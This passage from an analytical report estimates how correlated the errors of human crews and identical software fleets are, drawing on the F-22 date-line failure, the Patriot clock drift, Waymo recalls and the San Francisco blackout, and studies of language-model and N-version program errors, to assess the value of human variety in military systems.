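Investigations show that all these common causes exist. They cannot show how large ρ, the correlation between errors, is, because investigators mostly study cases where something went wrong. Suppose that an operator and a checker each err once in a hundred times, and that an accident happens only when both are wrong. In 100,000 tasks the operator errs about 1,000 times. If their errors are independent, the checker misses about 10 of these. If ρ is 0.3, the checker misses about 307. In both cases every accident file describes two people who made the same mistake, so a reader who sees only the files would probably conclude that the errors were correlated, even if they were independent.

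The bias can also run the other way, making a shared error look like one person's mistake, as Flight 587 did until investigators tested six other pilots in the simulator. Routine flight recordings or radar logs could sometimes show how many crews came through the same situation safely, but accident reports usually don't.

Surveys partly fill the gap. For *An International Survey of Transport Airplane Pilots' Experiences and Perspectives* (2010), Peterson, Haworth and colleagues questioned airline pilots on behalf of the American regulator, including those who had never been in an accident. AeroSafety World (2011) reports that 914 pilots gave answers suitable for analysis, and 37 of them said they had made rapid opposite rudder inputs. In answer to another question, 148 said they had overcontrolled the rudder or pushed it the wrong way, and 188 said they had seen a colleague do so. The pilots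 chose whether to answer, so these shares may not hold for pilots in general. But the answers show that errors like the first officer's were more common than the accident record suggested.

In the same survey, 57 per cent of pilots said they would consider using the rudder to recover from an upset at take-off, 40 per cent in the climb, 32 per cent in the cruise, 34 per cent in the descent and 58 per cent on landing. Pilots thus disagreed in every phase of flight. If using the rudder were always wrong, which is stricter than the official guidance, ρ would be only about 0.05 with the five phases weighted equally. Yet more than half of the pilots would be wrong at take-off and on landing, which meets the definition of mass failure. A low correlation protects a force from mass failure only if its crews' error rate is also low.

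## Estimating shared failure in a fleet running one software build

Pilots who took the same course may still disagree about when to use the rudder, whereas two copies of a program give the same output unless something other than the code differs between them. The argument from human variety assumes that nothing else differs, but in a working fleet something nearly always does.

### Why identical code can behave differently

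A program is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. The internal state is whatever the program has stored since it started, such as the time on its clock or the aircraft it is tracking. Two radars tracking one aircraft from different positions receive different inputs, and sensor noise changes each reading slightly. Machines that started at different times have different internal states. Some programs, including most language models, also draw random numbers as they run, so the same machine can produce different outputs for the same question.

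Small differences like these change the outcome only when the software's decision is a close call. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second machine errs in a situation where the first one has. If noise never matters, ρ is 1, as it is for identical inputs. If each failing situation makes only half the machines err, and the error rate is 1 per cent, ρ is still about 0.49. If all the machines err in one situation in a hundred, and half of them err in another one in a hundred, ρ is about 0.83. Noise therefore makes a fleet's errors nearly independent only if each failing situation affects a small share of the machines.

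The fleet's risk also depends on how often its machines meet the same situation. Suppose two machines meet the same situation with probability c and otherwise meet unrelated ones. Their overall error correlation is then c times their error correlation when they meet the same situation. If that correlation is 0.8 and c is 0.1, the overall correlation is 0.08. Even with identical code, c may be near 1 for two machines in one convoy and near 0 for two on different continents. Distance lowers the correlation between crews' errors in the same way, so a comparison of people with machines is fair only if both are equally spread out.

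### A condition that reaches every machine at once

In February 2007 the US Air Force sent F-22 fighters overseas for the first time, on a 12-hour flight from Hawaii to the Japanese island of Okinawa. Time reports that the jets' satellite navigation and communications began to fail about a third of the way there. The jets were crossing the International Date Line at the time. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints a CNN interview in which Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said that the fuel systems had failed too, and that the pilots had no attitude reference, which shows whether an aircraft is level. The pilots followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Shepperd thought they could have been in real trouble in bad weather or without the tankers.

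Accounts differ on how many aircraft this involved. FlightGlobal and iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* both give the number as 12. Cole's *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (2007), published four days after the flight, gives 12 as the size of the whole deployment. In March, The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) cited an Air Force colonel for a figure of six. Six is probably right, because 12 is easily explained as a confusion with the size of the deployment. The Air Force's own article, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), doesn't settle the matter because it mentions only the ten jets that reached Okinawa a week later.

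Some jets may have recovered better than others. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2007) says that some pilots cleared the fault by restarting their software, but the Air Force told The Honolulu Advertiser that several had tried this without success.

The exact cause is also uncertain, because the Air Force declined to give it. Time reports that none of the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code covered crossing the date line. iTnews suggests the problem was the jump in longitude from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not the change of date. In both accounts, the jets' location triggered the fault. The Air Force corrected the software on roughly 87 jets, but only those that flew to the line had failed, and they failed together because they arrived together. If they had crossed an hour apart, the first failure could have warned the others. A fault triggered by a date would have affected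 all of the jets at the same moment, wherever they were.

### A condition that builds up in each machine

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains a clock error that affected the Patriot air-defence system during the 1991 Gulf War. The system's computer counted time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where an incoming missile would appear next, it converted that count into a number with decimals. Its 24-bit registers lost a little precision in the conversion, and the loss grew the longer a battery ran. The radar processed only the area around the predicted position, so a wrong prediction could make it miss the missile.

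| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the area the radar searched no longer contained the incoming Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq was firing. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

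Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Two batteries with identical software could therefore have very different errors, depending on when their crews had last restarted them. Six batteries defended Dhahran's airfields and seaports. If each had restarted once a day, each would have been unable to track Scuds for the last four hours of its daily cycle, an error rate of one in six. The correlation between the batteries' failures would have depended on when each one restarted.

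| Restart schedule | Batteries unable to track Scuds | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All six at the same hour | None for 20 hours, then all six for four | 1 |
| Each at an hour chosen at random | One on average, and all six about once in 47,000 checks | 0 |
| One every four hours | Exactly one at any time | −0.2 |

The same code with the same error rate can therefore produce complete dependence, independence, or something slightly better than independence. Crews could have staggered their restarts without changing the software if someone had told them why staggering mattered.

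Shared assumptions made crews unlikely to notice the fault. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at one site, but in the Gulf it mostly stayed in fixed positions. American commanders also chose not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Both countries' machines had the fault, and it was exposed because their commanders had made different decisions about the recorders.

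Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. GAO reports that officials blamed wartime transport for the delay. *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that specialists gave the patch too little priority because they thought such long run times were unlikely. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one the batteries depended on one office's beliefs about how soldiers used them.

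GAO gives a running time only for the battery that failed. If the other five had also run for days, they shared the fault that night, and it was a mass failure, though only one battery's target revealed it. If their crews had restarted them recently, it was a single failure. An investigator would need the restart logs to tell which of these happened.

### A scene that the software misreads

When software misreads a scene, only machines that meet a similar scene will fail. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit this pattern. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. In the second, it displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because radars interfered with each other. Scharre reports that 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.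 If the batteries ran the same software, nearly all avoided these errors because they never met the conditions that caused them.

Driverless cars provide more recent cases, with better counts. In autumn 2025 cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove past stopped school buses because their software gave more weight to getting out of other vehicles' way than to staying still for a bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo told NHTSA, the American car-safety regulator, of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). According to the NTSB, 3,067 vehicles were on the recalled software. The citations therefore involved at most 0.4 per cent of the fleet over seven weeks, although some violations may have gone unrecorded.

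Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, about a recorded incident in which a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The Waymo then drove through an intersection where all other vehicles had stopped. The human drivers seem to have judged the scene better, but a single recording can't give an error rate for human drivers.

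Waymo issued another recall after one of its cars, with nobody aboard, encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The software could slow a car and then let it drive into standing water. NHTSA (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles as potentially affected by the fault, but the number that would fail together depends on how many encounter a flood on the same day. That could be none in dry weather and dozens when a storm hits a city where Waymo operates.

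Several cars can also misread the same scene. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that it had banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If such errors are rare, three independent ones at one site would be very unlikely, so the site probably caused the software's errors.

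### When a whole fleet needs help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. In some cases the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the way is clear, and waits for the answer.

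Waymo (2026) reported the official figures in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated for some time in the area without power, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, counts 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that share. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a figure of just over 800 cars, which implies that some stopped more than once.

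Identical software did not make every car fail at every dark signal. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, at most about 23 per cent of the crossings would have involved a long stop. Waymo says many stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

The timing suggests a more serious problem, because the first signals failed around noon but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At around 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections until a worker replied, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. The company told a city hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

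Such a system can fail suddenly when demand exceeds its capacity. Suppose that 70 assistants each answer one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes just over two minutes to answer, long enough to count as one of Waymo's 1,593 stops. A one-third rise in demand has made the fleet block the streets, even though no assistant has given a wrong answer.

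This mechanism differs from the F-22 and Patriot faults because each car's request lengthened the wait for the others. It also affects the argument for human control. If one event makes hundreds of semi-autonomous weapons request approval at once, there may be too few operators to answer in time, even if their judgement is varied and excellent.

SFCTA reports that at least three stalled cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The city called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic, so we can't tell whether half the cars in the area were ever stopped at the same time, which would meet the definition of mass failure.

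Human drivers faced the same dark signals under the same four-way-stop rule, but neither the filing nor the hearing gives a comparable count for them. Fortune (2025) describes other cars swerving around Waymos that had stopped in the middle of intersections, so at least some drivers kept going. Human drivers had trouble too. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of dead signals. Most likely, congestion and other drivers delayed people, while the Waymos had an additional cause of delay that no human driver shared.

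At the same hearing, Waymo said that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. If so, the city has the kind of fleet that worried Scharre, one whose machines err less often than people but can fail together. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power, but these changes address only one trigger of shared failure. Stalled Waymos contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

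### Measurements on copies of one AI model

Like the accident records for crews, these cases don't give a value for ρ. Researchers can easily measure ρ in language models by asking many copies the same questions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and offered one true and one false answer to each. Every copy saw the same words, so copies of the same model could differ only through random sampling, the chance element in how a model picks its next word.

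The error correlation between copies of one model averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. At 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 1.5. The researchers also ran simulated betting markets in which 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies of Llama traded on the answers. Markets of every size were right between 66 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single copy.

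A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The table lists the chance that two copies both err, calculated from the measured accuracy and correlation using the formula for joint failure.

| Temperature | Accuracy of one copy | ρ | Effective number of ten copies | Chance that two copies both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71.2% | 0.85 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 69.5% | 0.65 | 1.5 | 23% |
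| 1.0 | 69.3% | 0.54 | 1.7 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 61.9% | 0.21 | 3.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made joint errors rarer with little loss of accuracy. Raising it further to 1.5 again more than halved the correlation between the copies' errors, but hardly reduced joint errors, because each copy erred much more often. A low correlation is therefore not a benefit in itself, since a fleet can get one by making more random mistakes.

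Giving the copies different instructions worked better. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies to take different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. So a fleet can gain some variety even when every machine runs the same model.

Training also affects how alike the copies are. Preference optimisation is a stage that trains a model towards the answers people prefer. After this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger model from the same family. The training also made the larger model considerably more accurate, so its errors were fewer but more alike. Better training can have the same effect on crews' errors.

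Retraining a model from the same recipe produces less similar errors than copying it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two of their judges differed only in the training seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a group raised the group's effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

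At a correlation of 0.375, an unlimited number of such retrained models would be equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, compared with 1.5 for copies at 0.68. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks. Judges trained this way were also right only about 62 per cent of the time on average, not far above guessing, and guessing tends to lower the correlation between errors. The errors of more accurate models trained from one recipe could well be more correlated.

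### What applies to weapon software

The limit on what extra copies can add depends only on the correlation, so it applies to any fleet. The value of 0.68 is harder to apply to weapons, and two differences suggest their figure would be lower. Weapons' sensors never deliver exactly the same input to two machines, whereas the language models all read identical text. The language models' test was also built on common misconceptions, which may produce more shared errors than ordinary work does.

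Other differences suggest a higher correlation for weapon software than for the language models. Much weapon software draws no random numbers, so it lacks the one source of variety that the models had. The models also erred on about three questions in ten, while a military would field only software that seldom fails. Testing removes frequent faults, and those that remain tend to appear only under conditions that no tester tried, such as a flight across the date line or 100 hours of continuous running. Such faults can stop nearly every machine that meets the condition. For machines in the same situation, a correlation between about 0.5 and 1 therefore seems a reasonable assumption until someone measures it.

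The overall correlation between failures may still be much lower if the machines are far apart, started at different times or working on different tasks. An enemy who finds an input that triggers a failure can remove that protection by presenting the input to many machines at once.

A shared build also makes repair faster. Lockheed Martin had a patch for the F-22 within 48 hours, and Waymo updated all its cars for the school-bus fault in under two weeks. American Airlines retrained its A300 pilots more than a year after Flight 587 crashed. But a quick repair helps only after someone has found the fault, and a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

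A military could measure how correlated its machines' errors are more easily than it could for its crews. It could replay one recorded engagement through thousands of copies of the software, vary the sensor noise, viewing angle and running time within realistic limits, and count how many copies err. Repeating this over many engagements would give the share that errs in each, which is the only input to Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The result would cover only the conditions that the testers thought to vary. Such a test would have revealed the Patriot's fault, for example, only if the testers had thought to include a running time of four days.

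## Comparing people and machines on the same tasks

The error correlation of about 0.63 for the Halden crews is close to the 0.68 for copies of a language model, but a staged reactor emergency has little in common with a quiz about popular misconceptions. To find out whether people's or machines' errors are more alike, researchers need to give both the same items. Several have done this, or come close, with pictures, forecasts, short texts and a missile-defence program. In most of these tests the machines' errors were more alike than the people's, but some of the comparisons exaggerate the difference.

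### Recognising pictures

Geirhos and colleagues analysed a test in which each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw 1,280 of these pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose among 16 categories. The average error consistency (kappa) between two people was 0.33. It was 0.71 between two networks, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, although CORnet-S has feedback loops inspired by the brain and ResNet-50 has none. It was only about 0.07 between a network and a person, so a network's errors were almost no help in predicting which pictures a person would get wrong.

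At a correlation of 0.33, a group of people of any size is equivalent to at most about three independent observers. At 0.71, the limit is 1.4. The people worked alone, so their shared errors must have come mainly from some pictures being harder to recognise than others.

Later work suggests that the way researchers read out the networks' answers made some networks look too similar. The networks had learned to choose among 1,000 narrow categories, such as breeds of dog, and Geirhos and colleagues averaged these into the 16 broad ones. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found that this averaging gave the networks a shared bias towards certain answers, which raised their kappa. Most of the excess similarity disappeared when they fitted a new readout to the pictures themselves, but they did this for a set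 of line drawings, not for the pictures that gave 0.71.

Qian and colleagues also compared networks with two macaque monkeys on 3,200 pictures of everyday objects. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, and the researchers inferred their "decisions" from the activity of about 100 nerve cells in each animal. Kappa averaged 0.23 between networks, hardly more than the 0.22 between the monkeys. A different sample of cells would have produced somewhat different errors, and this noise probably makes the monkeys look less alike than they are. The study also can't show how much kappa varies between pairs of monkeys, because it included only one pair.

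Some of the networks in the same study were trained on pictures altered to fool them. Although these networks differed in design, their internal evidence for one answer over another correlated at 0.69 on average, compared with 0.57 for the two monkeys. Their correlation with conventionally trained networks was much lower. For these networks, a shared training method seems to have mattered more than a shared design, much as one course at American Airlines gave thousands of pilots the same habit.

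The human figure also varies from one set of pictures to another. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) calculated an average kappa of 0.49 for ten people who had identified 80 black silhouettes. The earlier 0.33 came from different pictures, so the new figure doesn't correct it. At a kappa of 0.49, a group of any size is worth no more than about two independent observers. The average person got 28 per cent of the silhouettes wrong. At that error rate, two people would both be wrong on about 18 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent.

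Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across the 45 pairs of people, but much of that range is probably due to chance rather than to some people erring very differently from others. With only 80 pictures, a pair whose true kappa is 0.49 could easily score from about 0.27 to 0.71. Differences in skill also lower kappa. The best of the ten people was right 84 per cent of the time and the worst 59 per cent, and two observers that far apart can't have a kappa above 0.43, however similar their errors are.

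Athreya and Malladi also tested 45 AI models on the silhouettes. Four commercial models were more accurate than the average person and matched the human pattern of errors at least as well as people match one another, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.59. Another 30 models were also more accurate than people but less similar to them, with a typical kappa of about 0.38. So the 2020 finding that people and networks share almost no errors no longer holds for the best models, at least on silhouettes. This weakens one reason for pairing an operator with a machine, because an operator who finds the same pictures hard will miss more of the machine's errors.

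### Forecasting events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors of different models correlated at 0.77 on average. This correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out the questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data.

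Spiro contrasts this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make the models' errors several times as correlated. The comparison is unreliable because Spiro takes the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues rather than from these 568 questions. It also holds only if both figures measure error in the same way.

The other problem is that the measure can be high even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose that two people each pick a probability between 0 and 100 per cent at random, without reading the question, and that half of the answers turn out to be "yes". Each person's error is their random number minus the outcome, which is the same for both. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the random number contributes 0.083, so the correlation of their errors is 0.25 / 0.333, or 0.75, nearly as high as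 the figure for the three models.

This calculation shows that 0.77 is not a value of ρ, which is zero when errors are independent, and that people scored in the same way might also correlate strongly. It doesn't show that the models' errors were unrelated, because the models did much better than random guessing. A fairer measure would count how often two models both favoured the wrong answer, and how often two individual people did so on the same questions.

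People who consult the same machine may also start to make the same errors. Spiro tested this on 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but no more than expected from people learning the truth as events unfolded. The test was weak, with only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because their own combined forecasts were much more accurate. A weapon crew with seconds to decide and a recommendation on the screen has more reason to do so.

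### Judging short texts

Language models now often grade the work of other models, and developers sometimes use several as a panel, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three datasets. In two of them, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each dataset had 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

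On the first dataset, the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge, at 71.8 per cent. On the other two datasets the correlations were 0.35 and 0.33, and the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

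Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these datasets. That implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, so the models' errors would be two to five times as correlated. However, Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of human answers. This preserves the effect of hard items. If 40 in 100 people mislabelled an item, two simulated people both get it wrong 16 per cent of the time. But it removes anything that two real annotators have in common across items, such as the same misunderstanding of the instructions.

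Counting the most common human label as correct also favours people. The third dataset offers only two answers, so a majority of the annotators can never be scored as wrong, although a majority of the models can. The test therefore cannot detect situations that most people misjudge, which is the human failure that matters most for the argument about weapons.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how closely models' labels match the spread of human labels on each item. It doesn't measure how far people's errors coincide, though its title suggests a direct comparison with people. For comparison, Li and colleagues use imaginary annotators whose labels they draw independently from that same spread. If 90 in 100 people make the same mistake on an item, the target is 90 per cent for the wrong label, and a group of imaginary annotators who mostly repeat the mistake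 scores well. The method builds shared human error into the target and makes any remaining differences between people independent by construction.

The results do show how alike the models are. The 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 imaginary annotators when judged by how well they reproduced the human spread, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 when judged by how varied their departures from it were. When judged only by whether their answers were right or wrong, as in Kohli's study, they were equivalent to about two independent votes, so increasing the panel from nine models to 32 had hardly helped.

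### Choosing the same wrong answer

Most of these figures measure only whether two units err on the same items. Scharre's claim is about making the same mistake in the same way, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to that. They compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another, using the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

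Random picking is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that on a question with three wrong options, three quarters of all errors go to the most tempting one and the rest split evenly between the other two. If two people answered independently and both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer about 59 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their figures show that models often make the same mistake, but not that they do so more often than people.

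Buying from several suppliers may add less variety than buyers hope. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, so products with different names may be nearly the same system.

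### Writing the same program

The test closest to weapons is an experiment on N-version programming, the practice that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities, working separately, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each also had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs.

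The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in ten thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Programs written far apart also failed together. One from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of the same inputs.

Some of the shared errors were conceptual. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One of the most experienced programmers, who had worked on real-time systems at two national laboratories, made several of the shared errors.

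Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was small and that the programs needed more testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence. They thought that professionals' errors might be less random than students'. If so, highly trained crews might also make more similar errors than the untrained people in most of these experiments.

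*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test software on their own. The 69 attempts used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the same kind of screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent.

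That is less than four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students, but the AI agents' programs were less independent than the students'. The ratio reflects how many inputs made programs fail together, but not how many programs failed on each. When the students' programs failed together, it was usually two, three or four of the 27. The vote totals that Ron and colleagues report are exactly consistent with 18 of the 48 AI-written programs all failing on the same 419 inputs.

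We can compare the two sets by how often two programs chosen at random both fail. Two of the students' programs both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, and two of the AI-written programs on about 57, even though the AI-written programs fail less often overall.

| | Written by students | Written by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | 702 | 387 |
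| Average failures per million inputs, majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Error correlation, ρ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Most programs known to fail on one input | 8 of 27 | 18 of 48 |

Voting cut the failures of the students' programs by a factor of nearly 20, but those of the AI-written programs only by a factor of three. Most of the gain for the AI-written programs came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average would have been 173 failures for one program and 123 for a vote of three. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is good evidence that voting protects against one unusually bad version, but voting did much less against the error that 18 programs shared.

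That error affected two of the launch conditions, which depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the programs gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

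Neither set came close to a mass failure. A majority vote among all 48 AI-written programs would have been right on those 419 inputs, because 30 of the programs handled them correctly.

Both experiments used the same specification, so neither shows how programs would fail on a different problem. The specification has been public since the 1980s, and some of the AI models' training data may have included discussions of it. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so they couldn't measure how similar two attempts by the same agent would be.

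For weapons, these experiments are better evidence about software suppliers than about crews. They suggest that dividing a military's machines among several separately written software builds could bring a large gain if people wrote the builds, and a smaller one if AI agents did.

### How far these tests are from real crews and fleets

The table lists the values that can reasonably go on one scale. It omits Spiro's forecasts because their correlation measures something else, and Kim and colleagues' figures because they concern which wrong answer the models chose.

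| Task | Between people | Between machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with mismatched shape and texture | 0.33 | 0.71, for two network designs |
| Silhouettes | 0.49 | no figure |
| Everyday objects | 0.22, for two monkeys | 0.23 |
| Labelling short texts | 0.08 to 0.16, simulated | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Writing an anti-missile program | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The values for people range from 0.02 to 0.49. They vary more from task to task than people and machines differ on any one task, so a planner can't take a general figure for human error from this table and apply it to air-defence crews.

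The lowest correlation is also less reassuring than it looks. The students' programs failed so rarely that, even with a correlation of 0.02, two of them failed together about 26 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On the silhouettes, where errors were common, a correlation of 0.49 only about doubled the rate of joint failure. The programs are also the only case in the table with errors about as rare as a military would want from its crews.

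The people in these tests worked alone, and nobody checked their answers, gave them orders or drilled them on a manual. Internal checks and a common doctrine would tend to make crews' errors more alike than those of the individuals in the table. Distance between crews makes their errors less alike, because crews in different places face different situations, whereas everyone in these experiments faced the same items.

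The machines in the table also differ from a real fleet, because nearly all the comparisons are between different models or separately written programs rather than copies of one build. The right-hand column is therefore closer to what a military could expect from a fleet with several builds than from a fleet with one.

The figures in both columns are probably too low for a real force facing a single situation, and these tests can't show which column is further off. They also didn't include an enemy trying to cause errors. A military could get much more accurate figures by testing its own crews and copies of one build on the same recorded engagements, including easy ones as well as hard ones.

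## Working out the advantage for a given force

A military that has not yet run such tests on its own crews and machines can still estimate the value of its crews' variety by using ranges for the numbers it lacks. It names the kind of situation it fears and counts the units that would face it together. It then chooses one range of ρ for crews and another for machines, and computes the chance of mass failure for each.

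### Choosing the inputs

The situation should be a kind of event, such as a friendly aircraft approaching with a dead identification transponder, rather than one exact scenario. Separate crews' errors correlate because some instances of an event are harder than others, and a single exact scenario has no such variation.

The choice also affects the error rate. Patriot crews went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days and 41,000 aircraft sorties, or over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, mistaking one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile produces about one false alarm for every real missile. Exercises with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would not have revealed the problem.

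The count should include only units that would meet the situation before anyone could warn them. For example, a hundred batteries split evenly among ten areas, each facing different aircraft, are closer to ten forces of ten than to one force of a hundred.

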